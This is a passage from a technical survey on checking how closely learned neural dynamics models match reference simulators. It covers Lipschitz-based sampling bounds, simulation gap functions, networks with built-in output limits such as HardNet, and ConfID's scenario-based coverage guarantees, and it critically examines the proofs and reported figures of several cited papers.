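3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve with a definite upper end, to these m numbers.
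4. Use the upper end of the fitted curve as the constant.

Unlike the plain maximum, the estimate can be higher than every observed slope. But its accuracy depends on the large slopes following the fitted curve all the way to the end, and a rare steep patch that no pair has hit doesn't affect the fit. Luo and colleagues note that such estimates are often tight but don't provide formal certificates.

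Noise is another difficulty because it can make nearby inputs give different outputs by chance. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for noise of known size by subtracting twice the output noise from each output difference and adding twice the input noise to each input distance. It also shows that (1/p)·ln(1/q) samples are enough to ensure, with probability above 1 − q, that less than a fraction p of random pairs violate the fitted limit. With p at 1% and q at 5%, that is 300 samples. The violating pairs, though fewer than 1%, can still have slopes of any size, and a planner that searches for errors in the model may reach the inputs where they occur.

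| Method | Works on | Sound? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | Network | Yes | Often very loose |
| Semidefinite program, one weight per neuron | Network | Yes | Expensive for large networks |
| Mixed-integer program | ReLU network | Yes, and exact on a bounded region | Can take exponentially long |
| Constant fixed by design | Network | Yes | Poor fit if the constant is too small |
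| Largest sampled slope | Network or simulator | No | Never above the true constant |
| Extreme-value estimate | Network or simulator | No | Relies on an assumed distribution |

A sound Lipschitz constant for the simulator has to come from outside the runs, for example from a physical limit on forces. Otherwise the constant is an estimate, and the bound on the gap between the model and the simulator holds only if that estimate is not too low.

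### Planning where the data are dense

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) built a planner on the sampling inequality. Their learned model is a neural network, and their reference is the true system, which was simulated in the experiments. They define a *trusted domain* as all points within a distance r of some training point and plan only inside it, rather than trying to cover a fixed region.

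Within that domain, the covering radius is at most r and the error is at most L·r plus the largest training error. This error must be smaller than r for the planner to confirm, using a single nearby training point, that the system will stay in the domain despite the error. The method therefore works only if L is below 1, meaning that the network's error changes slowly, and it returns a failure otherwise.

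They estimate L with the extreme-value method and add two safeguards. The first is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the reverse Weibull curve fits the observed slopes, and the method stops if the fit is poor. The second adds an allowance based on the standard error of the fit, so that the result exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability, 97.5% in the experiments. The full guarantee needs three constants, L and one for each of two parts of the learned model, so the overall confidence is 0.975³, or about 92.7%.

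Knuth and colleagues note that this probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. The fit test is also weak support, because their p-values of 0.37 to 0.58 show only that the data are consistent with the curve, not that its upper end is in the right place.

In execution, a feedback rule chooses an input at every step that would bring the system back to the plan if the learned model were exact. This keeps the error from building up over time, but it requires at least as many controls as state variables. The results were:

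| System | Training points | Points for estimating L | L with allowance | Guaranteed error | Worst observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor near hover | 9 million | 1 million | 0.216 | 0.134 | About 0.01 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | 2,475 | 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Same arm, with obstacles | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

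No error exceeded its bound in 20 to 100 runs per system, and the planner's robots did not collide with anything. A standard planner using the same kind of learned model left the region covered by the data, and its robots drifted off course and hit obstacles. The arm is the hardest case to trust because its 275 estimation points form only 137 pairs if each point is used once, and the method has to divide these into batches and extrapolate from the largest slope in each. With obstacles, the worst error came within 4% of the bound.

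### Simulation gap functions

A single bound on the gap between f and M is looser than necessary over most of D if the two agree closely there. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) replaces it with a function γ(x, u) that bounds the gap separately at each state and input. In that paper, the controller's model f is a short set of equations and M is a detailed simulator, but the inequality is the same if f is a network.

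The method runs the learned model f and the simulator on a grid of states and inputs, then fits a combination of simple terms, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, that lies on or above every sampled gap between the two and has the lowest possible maximum. Adding a Lipschitz margin extends this bound to points between samples. The controller treats the resulting bound, γ, as the size of a disturbance, which makes f with γ a covering model of the simulator.

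For a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator, reducing the covering radius from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the largest bound on angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056. A controller designed from the equations alone let the simulated pendulum leave its safe range, but one designed with γ kept it inside. The paper says the method has "100% correctness guarantees", but these depend on the accuracy of Lipschitz constants estimated from a finite number of runs.

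Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a small network for γ, because a poor choice of simple terms can make the bound too loose. Let rₓ and rᵤ be the covering radii for states and inputs, L₁ the constant of the γ network, and L₂ₓ and L₂ᵤ the constants of the gap itself with respect to state and input. Their theorem is that, for each state variable,

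|M(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) + L₁√(rₓ² + rᵤ²) + L₂ₓrₓ + L₂ᵤrᵤ.

The proof relates the true gap at (x, u) to γ at the same point through the nearest sample. At the sample, training ensures that γ is at least as large as the gap. Between the sample and (x, u), the true gap changes by at most L₂ₓrₓ + L₂ᵤrᵤ, and γ changes by at most L₁√(rₓ² + rᵤ²). L₁ is sound because training enforces it with a semidefinite matrix inequality, but L₂ₓ and L₂ᵤ are extreme-value estimates.

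Their main example is a robot with Mecanum wheels, which let it move in any direction, in the Gazebo simulator. The covering radii are 0.01 and 0.014, L₁ is 10, and the estimated constants of the gap are about 1.03. The added margin is therefore

10 × √(0.01² + 0.014²) + 1.03 × (0.01 + 0.014) ≈ 0.172 + 0.025 ≈ 0.20.

The fitted γ peaks at 0.11 for one coordinate, so the full bound reaches about 0.31. A step lasts 0.3 seconds and the top commanded speed is 1, so the robot can move at most 0.3 per step along that axis. Where the bound is highest, the allowed disturbance could cancel any command. The paper gives the constants and the fitted maxima but never adds them up. It reports that the robot hit an obstacle under a controller based on the equations alone and reached its target under one that used the gap function. That is a good result for the controller, but it is little evidence of whether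 the bound is tight or even correct.

Most of the margin comes from the γ network, not the simulator. A constant bound has L₁ = 0, so it would avoid that part of the margin. The sampled gaps are all at most 0.11, so the basic inequality gives a bound of 0.11 + 0.025 = 0.135 everywhere. The neural bound is at least 0.197, even where the fitted γ is zero. With the published constants, the neural bound is therefore looser across the whole region. A γ network with L₁ = 1 would need a margin of only 0.042, if it could still fit the data.

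All of this assumes that the simulator gives the same output every time. Gazebo does not, because it models noise in sensors and motors. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, returned to a wheeled TurtleBot from the 2024 paper and ran its controller 1,000 times from one starting position. The robot collided with an obstacle in 44 runs.

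Their new version bounds the gap between f and the simulator's *average* next state. They run the simulator 1,000 times at each grid point, average the results, and add allowances for error in those averages. With the new controller, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the average, and the average of many paths can avoid an obstacle that some of the paths hit.

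The stated confidence of 95.95% is doubtful for two reasons. First, the proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its true value. That bound applies to one state and input at a time, but the proof treats it as holding at all grid points at once, which doesn't follow. Second, the published settings are inconsistent. For the robot's position, the paper's formula gives a failure probability of 7% with a variance bound of 0.007, an allowance of 0.01 and 1,000 runs, but the paper uses 0.28%.

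The bound is also large, at 0.112 for each position coordinate, while the robot can move at most 0.01 in one step. A controller that plans for the worst case must allow for a disturbance about eleven times the robot's largest move, so it cannot guarantee progress.

### How many samples does it take?

The number of samples needed for a given covering radius grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten values are enough to sample one input coarsely. The glucose networks of Kushner and colleagues have 14 inputs, so sampling them all at the same spacing would take 10¹⁴ runs of a patient simulator, or more than 3,000 years at a thousand runs per second. Excluding implausible histories would reduce the count, but not to a practical number.

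Knowing the equations helps here because halving the spacing cuts the error of a tangent to a quarter, but only halves a Lipschitz margin. With the spacecraft example's seven inputs, reducing the error to a quarter takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many boxes with tangents, but 4⁷ = 16,384 times as many samples with a Lipschitz constant.

Halving the Lipschitz constant L doubles the allowed spacing between grid points. Large constants had forced earlier tools to use very fine grids when checking safety conditions. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) also used a grid, but they tightened the constants by weighting the neurons in each layer differently when measuring distances, and they refined the grid only around points where a finer grid could help.

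The Lipschitz constant is also harder to estimate in high dimensions. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which the function is steepest at a single point. Two samples then have to land close to that point, on opposite sides and in nearly the right direction, which rarely happens with random sampling in many dimensions. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also finds that estimating the constant gets harder with dimension for every function.

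Practical studies find ways to avoid the full number of runs. In the 2024 TurtleBot example, the state is a position on a 10-by-10 floor and a heading, and the covering radius is 0.0087. Covering that region would take at least 228 million states, each with 441 inputs, or about 100 billion runs. But Sangeerth and colleagues report only 7.3 hours for data collection and fitting combined. A radius of 0.0087 is half a degree in radians, so they probably varied only the heading, in steps of one degree. That is reasonable on a uniform floor, where the robot moves the same way everywhere, but the guarantee then also depends on this symmetry.

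Knuth and colleagues need fewer samples because they don't try to cover the whole input space. Their arm has seven joint angles and at least seven controls, so 2,475 points spread evenly would give fewer than two values per input. Their data instead follow an expert's movements, and the guarantee holds only near those movements. This approach could suit a controller with a few routine tasks, but it is less useful in an emergency, when the controller may need an action far from anything in the data.

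### Contact and switching

Some simulators, such as the bouncing ball, have no finite Lipschitz constant. The ball's next velocity jumps by 3.6 m/s, so the slope between two samples a distance h apart on either side of the jump is about 3.6/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. The covering radius is h/2, so the margin, which is the product of this slope and the radius, stays at 1.8 m/s however fine the grid is.

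Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, name two sources of such jumps in robotics: impacts, and stiction, the friction that holds an object still until a force overcomes it. Modelling contact as a stiff spring makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but it can still be enormous. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, varied only the stiffness of a simple simulated system and found that with higher stiffness, networks trained and generalised dramatically worse and used data much less efficiently. A robot that makes contact with things therefore tends to have both a larger sampled gap and a larger margin.

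An engineer can look for jumps by refining the grid and tracking the largest slope. If that slope keeps rising in proportion to the number of samples per axis, the simulator probably has a jump. Random pairs are much less likely to reveal one, because most are far apart and a jump of 3.6 m/s over a long distance produces only a small slope.

Gear changes and safety cut-offs cause the same problem, but they are easier to handle if the simulator reports its current mode. The engineer can then estimate a separate constant for each mode and bound the gap at a point using only samples from the same mode. The engineer can't locate the boundary between modes exactly from samples, so points that could belong to either mode need a wider tolerance, or the controller has to stay away from them.

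## Can a network be built so that it cannot leave the tolerance?

The methods described so far check a finished network, and a network that fails needs more training. The alternative is to limit the network's outputs so that it conforms whatever weights it learns. The sign constraints in the glucose network M3 enforce a law this way. To keep the network pointwise close to the reference, Sridhar and colleagues divide the inputs into cells and restrict the network's outputs in each cell to a range that the reference produces there.

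### Output limits for each cell

The method has to run M but doesn't need its equations. Write x again for the state and input together.

1. Take the inputs from the training data and add extra inputs from regions where the facts in M matter most, such as a car at rest. The extra inputs need no recorded next state.
2. Summarise all these inputs with a few hundred or a few thousand representative points, which the paper calls *memories*.
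3. Assign every input to its nearest memory. The inputs that share a memory form a *Voronoi cell*, whose flat sides lie halfway between neighbouring memories.
4. Sample points in each cell, run M at each of them, and record the lowest and highest value of every output. These are the cell's limits, lo and up.
5. Train the network f(x) = lo(x) + σ(h(x))·(up(x) − lo(x)).

In the last step, h is an ordinary neural network and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Whatever h returns, f stays between the limits of the cell that contains x.

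The algorithm in step 2 is a growing neural gas. For each input in turn, it moves the nearest memory and its linked neighbours slightly towards the input, then links the two memories nearest to the input. It periodically adds a memory where the existing ones fit the data worst.

*Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Dynamics Models to Natural Constraints* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2023), a workshop version of the paper, gives the details of training. The loss combines the prediction error on recorded transitions with a penalty for deviating from M, which also applies at the extra inputs. In the glucose experiment, the limits started wider and tightened during training, which gave the optimiser more useful gradients. The guarantee holds for any weights once the final limits are in place, so these training details do not affect it.

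### Why sampled limits are enough

Step 4 finds only some of M's values in a cell, so the recorded range may be narrower than the true one. The paper's key lemma shows that this is harmless.

Take a cell of diameter d, meaning that no two of its points are farther apart than d. Consider one output of M, with Lipschitz constant L, and let z be any value between lo and up. Sampling found a point a where M equals lo and a point b where M equals up. If the whole region is convex, so is the cell, and the straight line from a to b stays inside it. M is continuous, so along that line it takes every value between lo and up. At some point c on the line, therefore, M(c) = z. For any x in the cell,

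|M(x) − z| = |M(x) − M(c)| ≤ L‖x − c‖ ≤ L·d.

The network's output f(x) is always such a value z, so f is within L·d of M throughout the cell. If L is the largest constant of any output and d is the largest diameter of any cell, the tolerance for the whole region the cells cover is ε = L·d.

Missing an extreme value of M only makes the limits narrower. If step 4 took one sample per cell, the two limits would be equal and f would be constant in each cell. f would still conform, but it would have learned nothing from the data.

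The lemma requires a Lipschitz constant for M but, unlike the general sampling inequality, not for the network, because the limits already restrict the network's output. For a closed simulator, M's constant can only be estimated, so the guarantee is again only as reliable as that estimate. The lemma also requires M to be continuous. If a cell contained the bouncing ball's jump, its limits would be −2 and 1.6 m/s, and the network could return 0, a velocity that M never produces there.

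### How small is the guaranteed gap?

The engineer sets ε indirectly, through the size of the cells. In the car example, with the acceleration held fixed, M changes by up to 1 m/s for each 1 m/s of speed. Cells 1 m/s wide therefore guarantee a gap of at most 1 m/s, about eighteen times the worst gap of the unconstrained network. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.06 m/s would take 500 cells.

Most of that is avoidable. With limits on the predicted change in speed, which also tightened the Lipschitz bound, 30 cells of 1 m/s each would be enough.

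Dividing the input region finely enough is harder when the network has more inputs. The glucose network in the paper has 30, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰ cells, more than a billion. The experiment used at most 2,000. If 2,000 equal cells had the same shape as the whole region, each would still be 78% as wide as the region in every direction, and the guaranteed tolerance would be only about a fifth smaller than with no division. Real glucose histories cluster together, so many cells are probably much smaller, but the guarantee for the region depends on the largest cell.

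### Three experiments

Sridhar and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary networks and with networks trained by the augmented Lagrangian method, which uses an adjustable penalty but no output limits. The last column shows how much closeness to M improved on the extra inputs.

| Source of data | Reference M | Network inputs | Extra inputs | Gap to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA car | Unicycle equations | 3 states, 2 controls | Car at rest | Average about 10,000 times smaller, largest about 1,000 times |
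| UVA/Padova patient | Linear time-series model with negative insulin weights | 10 past values each of glucose, insulin and meals | Mostly lower starting glucose and small meals | About 10 times smaller |
| PyBullet drone | Quadrotor equations | 20 states, 4 controls | Hovering | Up to a million times smaller |

For the car, the constrained networks were trained on 15,000 recorded transitions, with 500, 1,000 or 2,500 memories. More memories brought the network closer to M, but its prediction error was equal to or slightly higher than that of the other networks. Training took fewer than 300 gradient steps, compared with 12,000 for the augmented Lagrangian method. In the 20-step test from standstill, the constrained networks predicted almost no movement, although the lemma would allow a change of up to ε in the first step alone.

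The glucose network forecasts 25 minutes ahead. To test the insulin law, Sridhar and colleagues took subsets of the test data, raised the insulin by a random amount between 0.6 and 1.0, and measured how far the forecast rose when it should have fallen:

| Network | Largest violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Constrained, 1,000 cells | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
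| Constrained, 1,500 cells | 0.20 | 0.0027 |
| Constrained, 2,000 cells | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

The penalty alone barely reduced the violations, but with 2,000 cells, the average violation fell by a factor of about 500 and the largest by a factor of 22.

These are measurements on sampled inputs, and the lemma doesn't guarantee anything close to them. Inside one cell, the network may return any value between the limits, so its forecast could rise with insulin by the full width of that range. A solver search like the one in the 2020 glucose study would probably find violations larger than 0.18.

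### What do the limits cost in accuracy?

Limits that keep the network near M could also keep it away from the truth. The paper has a theorem about this cost, for a version that clips instead of using a sigmoid: outputs inside the limits stay as they are, and outputs outside move to the nearer limit. Suppose that the unclipped network h is within η of the true system at every input, and that the true system is itself within ε of M. According to the theorem, the clipped network is then within

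2η + L_h·d

of the true system, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h and d is the diameter of the largest cell. On this account, adding memories reduces the cost.

However, the proof has a gap because it assumes that in every cell the outputs of h reach at least as far as both limits, which need not be true. For example, suppose a single input x lies between 0 and 2, the reference is M(x) = max(0, x − 1), and the true system always returns 0.5. The two cells meet at x = 1. Each has diameter 1 and M has Lipschitz constant 1, so ε is 1, and the true system is never more than 0.5 from M. A network that always returns 0.5 makes no error and has L_h = 0, so the theorem implies that clipping adds no error. But M is 0 throughout the first cell, so both limits there are 0, and clipping changes the correct output of 0.5 to 0.

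Clipping never moves two numbers farther apart, so the error after clipping is at most η plus the distance from the true value to the cell's range. As memories are added, the cells shrink and their limits approach M, so the network's output approaches M's and takes on all of M's error. In the experiments the prediction error hardly rose, probably because the cells were still large enough for the networks' outputs to differ from M's.

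### Cell borders and uncovered inputs

The limits change abruptly from one cell to the next, and the sigmoid makes the prediction jump with them. In the car example with zero acceleration, the cell from 9 to 10 m/s has limits of 8.919 and 9.900 m/s, and the next cell has limits of 9.900 and 10.879 m/s. The inner network h is continuous, so σ(h) has nearly the same value q just below and just above 10 m/s. The prediction is 8.919 + 0.981q just below and 9.900 + 0.979q just above, a jump of about 0.98 m/s whatever q is. M predicts 9.900 m/s on both sides, so the network must differ from M by at least 0.49 m/s on one of them.

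Training can confine this error to a thin band of speeds, but a planner's search could still find it, and a gradient-based solver could fail there. Clipping mostly avoids the problem because it barely changes the output of a network that already agrees with M. With more inputs, the ranges of neighbouring cells usually overlap, which reduces the forced jump.

The guarantee also holds only for inputs inside the cells. If the software uses the nearest memory for any input, a car at 40 m/s gets the limits of the cell from 29 to 30 m/s. The prediction then cannot exceed 29.1 m/s, although M predicts 38.4 m/s. The unconstrained network was off by only 0.25 m/s at that speed, so the limits increase the error here. A controller should therefore check that an input lies in the covered region before it relies on the prediction.

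In a later method for robot controllers that imitate an expert, the limits depend on the distance to the nearest memory. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, compute each action as

e^(−λr)·a + (1 − e^(−λr))·R·tanh(h(x)),

where a is the action stored at the nearest memory, r is the distance to it, λ sets how quickly its influence fades, and R is the largest allowed action. At a memory the network repeats the stored action. Far from all memories it can choose anything between −R and R, so unfamiliar inputs don't inherit limits that are too narrow. Some of the jump remains, because a still switches at the border, but its effect shrinks by the factor e^(−λr). A dynamics model could use the same formula with M's prediction in place of the stored action, although far from the memories it would then have no useful tolerance.

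### Running the reference at every prediction

If M is fast enough to run whenever the network runs, the cells are unnecessary. An engineer can clip the network's output to the range from M(x) − ε to M(x) + ε. The guarantee then holds at every input for any ε the engineer chooses, with no need for a Lipschitz constant or cell borders. This would have been possible for all three references in the experiments, since they are short formulas. Cells are more useful when M is a slow simulator that an engineer can sample in advance but cannot call thousands of times for every control decision.

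*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives the theory for this kind of clipping. Its final layer enforces limits of the form b_low(x) ≤ A(x)·y ≤ b_high(x) on the output y, where the limits and the matrix A may depend on the input x. If the output breaks a limit, a formula moves it exactly onto that limit without breaking those it already meets. The method requires that the limits do not contradict each other and that the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can have no more rows than there are outputs. If A is the identity matrix and the limits are M(x) ± ε, the formula reduces to ordinary clipping.

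They also prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, networks with the layer can do the same for every function in that class that satisfies the limits. The true system satisfies the limits only if it stays within ε of M. If it doesn't, the network cannot match it, however much data it has.

Limits on the output can also enforce some laws exactly. "Braking never increases speed" requires the next speed to be at most the current speed, which is just another upper limit. The insulin law is different because it compares forecasts for two doses, and no limit on a single forecast can express it. But the two kinds of constraint can be combined. Suppose that M obeys the insulin law, and let

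f(x) = M(x) + ε·tanh(g(x)),

where g is a network with the sign constraints of M3. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, f is always within ε of M. More insulin cannot raise M(x) or g(x), and tanh is an increasing function, so more insulin cannot raise f(x) either. This network satisfies both the tolerance and the law at every input, by construction.

### Penalties compared with hard limits

Most attempts to build knowledge into a network add a penalty to the training loss. Penalties are popular because they work with almost any constraint and don't increase the network's running time. But they apply only at the training inputs, and even there training has to balance them against accuracy.

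Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and evaluated them on the wider range from −2 to 2. The output had to avoid certain regions. DC3, an earlier method, corrects each output with a few gradient steps.

| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.85 | 3.16 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0.00 |

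The violations were slightly worse with the penalty than with no constraint. HardNet was also much more accurate, because the limits supplied correct information where there were no data. This advantage depends on the limits being right.

Hard limits can also worsen other measures of performance. In a second test, Min and Azizan trained controllers to steer past two obstacles while keeping a cost function low. The penalty version had a cost of 480 but violated the safety condition by up to 6.9. HardNet never violated it, but its cost was 519, about 8% higher. In the two tests, HardNet's networks also took 6 to 12 times as long to run as plain ones, which matters for a planner that calls the model many times per decision.

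In the hybrid glucose network of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy competed with agreement with the physiological equation during training. One loss measured the forecast's error and the other its disagreement with the equation. The median cosine similarity between the gradients of these losses was −0.90 in periods with basal insulin records, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Training therefore produced a compromise between the two. A variant that halved the weight on the agreement loss, and also fitted the equation directly to the measurements, responded in the expected direction significantly less often in three of the tests.

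Choosing the penalty's weight is difficult for the same reason. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) tried weights from 0.1 to 100 on a model of a distillation process and found it hard to pick one that worked for both the fit and the constraints. The weight also has no physical meaning. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), which applies HardNet's layer to a learned dynamics model, notes that a hard limit on closeness is in the same units as the model's output, while the violation left by a penalty depends on arbitrary scaling.

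### More complicated constraints

A tolerance around M needs only one lower and one upper limit per output, but engineers may want to add constraints that involve several outputs at once. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes HardNet's restriction on the number of linear constraints and keeps both the guarantee and the expressive power. *ShardNet* (2026) allows the permitted outputs to lie in several separate regions with flat sides, and uses a classifier to choose among them. The paper applies this to controllers, but it could also suit models of contact. Near the bouncing ball's jump, one region could surround 1.6 m/s and the other −2 m/s, and the network could switch between them, which a continuous network cannot do. The network could still choose the wrong region, so a tolerance would have to use M to determine which one applies.

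Curved constraints usually require a repeated correction, and the guarantee then depends on the number of steps. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) moves each output to the nearest point of a convex set. After a finite number of steps, the output satisfies the equalities but may still slightly violate the inequalities. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles general nonlinear constraints by repeatedly linearizing them around the current output and correcting it. The violation provably shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, provided that the constraints are smooth and the violated ones do not become nearly redundant. An engineer who stops after a fixed number of steps has to add the remaining violation to the tolerance.

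Other designs put the limits on physical parameters. In the racing model of Ali and colleagues, a network estimates coefficients for the tyres, drivetrain and actuators, a "physics guard layer" keeps them within set bounds, and ordinary vehicle equations compute the next state. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes similar vehicle models that use sigmoids to bound the coefficients. Such a model obeys every law that holds for all allowed parameter values. How far it can differ from a particular reference depends on the equations. In the car example, letting the network choose a drag coefficient between 0.008 and 0.012 instead of 0.01 would allow a gap of up to 0.18 m/s at 30 m/s and none at rest. However, the network can't learn any effect that the equations leave out.

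Conformance can also be added to a finished predictor. *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) infers a control input that would explain each step of a predicted trajectory, then recomputes the next state from that input using known physics plus a learned correction. On recorded vehicle trajectories, this reduced the average one-step gap to a bicycle model, a simple set of vehicle equations, from about 0.17 to 0.007. But the average distance between predicted and recorded positions became 1.57 to 1.83 times as large. Each correction starts from the previous corrected state, so a small change at one step can shift the rest of the trajectory.

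## What can be concluded from recorded runs alone?

Without M's equations or a Lipschitz constant, recorded runs can't show that a model is accurate at every point of a region. They can show how likely a new run is to leave the range of behaviour the model allows, whether the runs come from a closed simulator, a car or a patient. This probability applies only to new runs that arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

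### Fitting the smallest uncertainty sets

The engineers who modelled the brake unit added uncertainty to their network until its reachable sets enclosed every recorded run. ConfID, the method that Lützow and colleagues used to compare conformance relations, generalizes this procedure. It leaves the given model unchanged and looks for the smallest uncertainty sets that, when added to the model, allow it to account for every recorded run.

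The engineer first lists the places where uncertainty can enter, such as the starting state, the inputs or the sensor readings. ConfID then finds a *scaling factor* for each source, a number that sets the size of its uncertainty.

Take a car without drag, so that any unexpected change in speed persists. Suppose there are two sources of uncertainty: a disturbance that changes the speed by up to a in every step, and sensor noise of up to b in every reading. These are the differences between measured and predicted speed, in m/s, for two recorded runs:

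| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Run B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

After k steps, the model allows a difference of up to ka + b. Over three steps these limits add up to 6a + 3b, and ConfID minimises a total of this kind. Reproducing run A requires 3a + b ≥ 0.3. Run B swings by 0.2 m/s between readings. The disturbance can account for up to a of that swing and the noise in the two readings for up to 2b, so a + 2b ≥ 0.2. The smallest total that satisfies both conditions is 0.66, with a = 0.08 and b = 0.06.

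Those conditions are for trace conformance, which requires one run of the model to match all three readings. For reachset conformance, a = 0.1 and b = 0 would be enough, with a total of 0.6. But with those values the model could not produce run B, because its speed could not fall by 0.2 m/s in one step.

The total and the conditions are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. For a nonlinear model, ConfID uses the tangent to the model along each predicted run. It then widens the model's uncertainty by the tangent's largest possible error, so that the original model can also reproduce the recordings. This widening matters most for simulation conformance. Without it, the share of runs that the model could reproduce in a test with a simulated quadrotor fell from about 90% to 70% as the disturbances grew. With it, the model reproduced about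 96% of new runs, and its sets were 7% to 30% larger.

### How likely is a new run to be covered?

The fitted sets cover all n recorded runs by construction. To see why they should also cover most new ones, imagine adding one new run to the recordings. If all n + 1 runs come from the same distribution and are independent, each is equally likely to be the new one. The new run can fall outside the fitted sets only if including it would have changed the solution. In a linear program with d scaling factors, at most d runs can have that effect. The new run is therefore uncovered with probability at most d/(n + 1), and the expected coverage is at least

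1 − d/(n + 1).

This is an average over all the sets of recordings that the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set could give lower coverage. A second bound deals with this. For any failure rate p, the coverage is at least 1 − p with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The sum is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Both bounds come from *scenario optimization*, the theory of decisions that have to satisfy randomly sampled constraints.

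The pendulum model has five scaling factors, for the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, a disturbance and the sensor noise. With 500 recorded runs, expected coverage is at least 99%. The second bound gives at least 95% coverage with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

Neither bound depends on the size of the model or the number of inputs, whereas a Lipschitz grid would need 10¹⁴ runs for a glucose network with 14 inputs. The bounds don't depend on the model's accuracy either, because a poor model gets larger sets.

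But high coverage takes many runs. The required number grows in proportion to 1/p, so 99.99% coverage for the pendulum would take more than 230,000 runs. Even 98% is low for a controller that is always on. A glucose controller that forecasts every five minutes makes 288 forecasts a day, and at 98% coverage an average of almost six a day would fall outside their sets.

Like average error, coverage can hide failures at dangerously low glucose. If 5% of runs go that low, the sets could miss all of them and still have 95% coverage.

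### Tests on a pendulum, a quadrotor and an industrial robot

Lützow and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the one in the model. They fitted sets 2,400 times, using 50 to 200 runs each time, and measured their coverage on 1,000 new runs. Coverage fell below the 99% confidence bound in 5 cases, while the bound allows 24. The bound is cautious because fewer than d runs usually determine the solution. For reachset and trace conformance, d was 5, but an average of 2.2 to 2.7 runs determined the solution.

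They then compared ConfID with a simpler method, the *residual box*, on three systems. The residual box method draws a box around the prediction errors from most of the runs, then adjusts its size using the remaining runs. The simulated quadrotor was 5% heavier than in its model, and the robot data were recordings of a six-jointed KUKA industrial arm. Each method used 200 runs, and the table gives the average coverage of new runs for trace conformance.

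| System | Scaling factors | Guaranteed for ConfID | ConfID | Residual box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 97.5% | 98% | 98% |
| Quadrotor | 16 | 92.0% | 97% | 91% |
| Robot | 7 | 96.5% | 98% | 96% |

The residual box's sets were also larger, by about 30% per output for the quadrotor and 10% for the robot. Its results varied more too. In 50 repetitions with the quadrotor, ConfID always covered at least 90% of new runs, while the residual box fell short in up to 16. One reason is that the residual box used only 12 of the 200 runs to adjust its size, whereas all 200 count towards ConfID's bound. Fitting ConfID's sets for trace conformance took about five seconds or less on average.

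The robot result applies only to the 34 recorded trajectories, because each "run" was a half-second window taken at random from those recordings. New windows from the same trajectories fit the sets well, but this does not show how the sets would perform on a different trajectory. The engineers also had to choose the sources of uncertainty carefully, because giving every input its own factor would have meant at least 24 factors and therefore a much weaker guarantee from 200 runs.

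### Does the method work for ReLU networks?

ConfID requires a twice continuously differentiable model because it uses the model's curvature to bound the tangent's error. Networks with smooth units such as tanh meet this requirement, but ReLU networks don't because they have kinks.

An engineer could replace each ReLU with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(kz))/k, which differs from max(0, z) by at most ln(2)/k. In the car network, k = 10 would change the output by no more than 0.0021 m/s. However, the curvature at z = 0 is proportional to k, so a closer approximation of the ReLU requires a larger allowance for the tangent's error. The robot's friction term also changes steeply near zero speed, and for some of the fitted models the allowance grew without limit over several steps.

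The probability bounds themselves do not need smoothness, since they hold for the tangents. So ConfID could probably handle a ReLU network if the controller also used the tangents instead of the network. But all three models tested were physical equations, so its performance with trained networks is unknown.

A related method, *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025), places the uncertainty inside a feed-forward network and fits the size of that uncertainty with a single linear program. Each sample is one input with its output, so for a one-step dynamics model the method would cover single steps but not whole runs.

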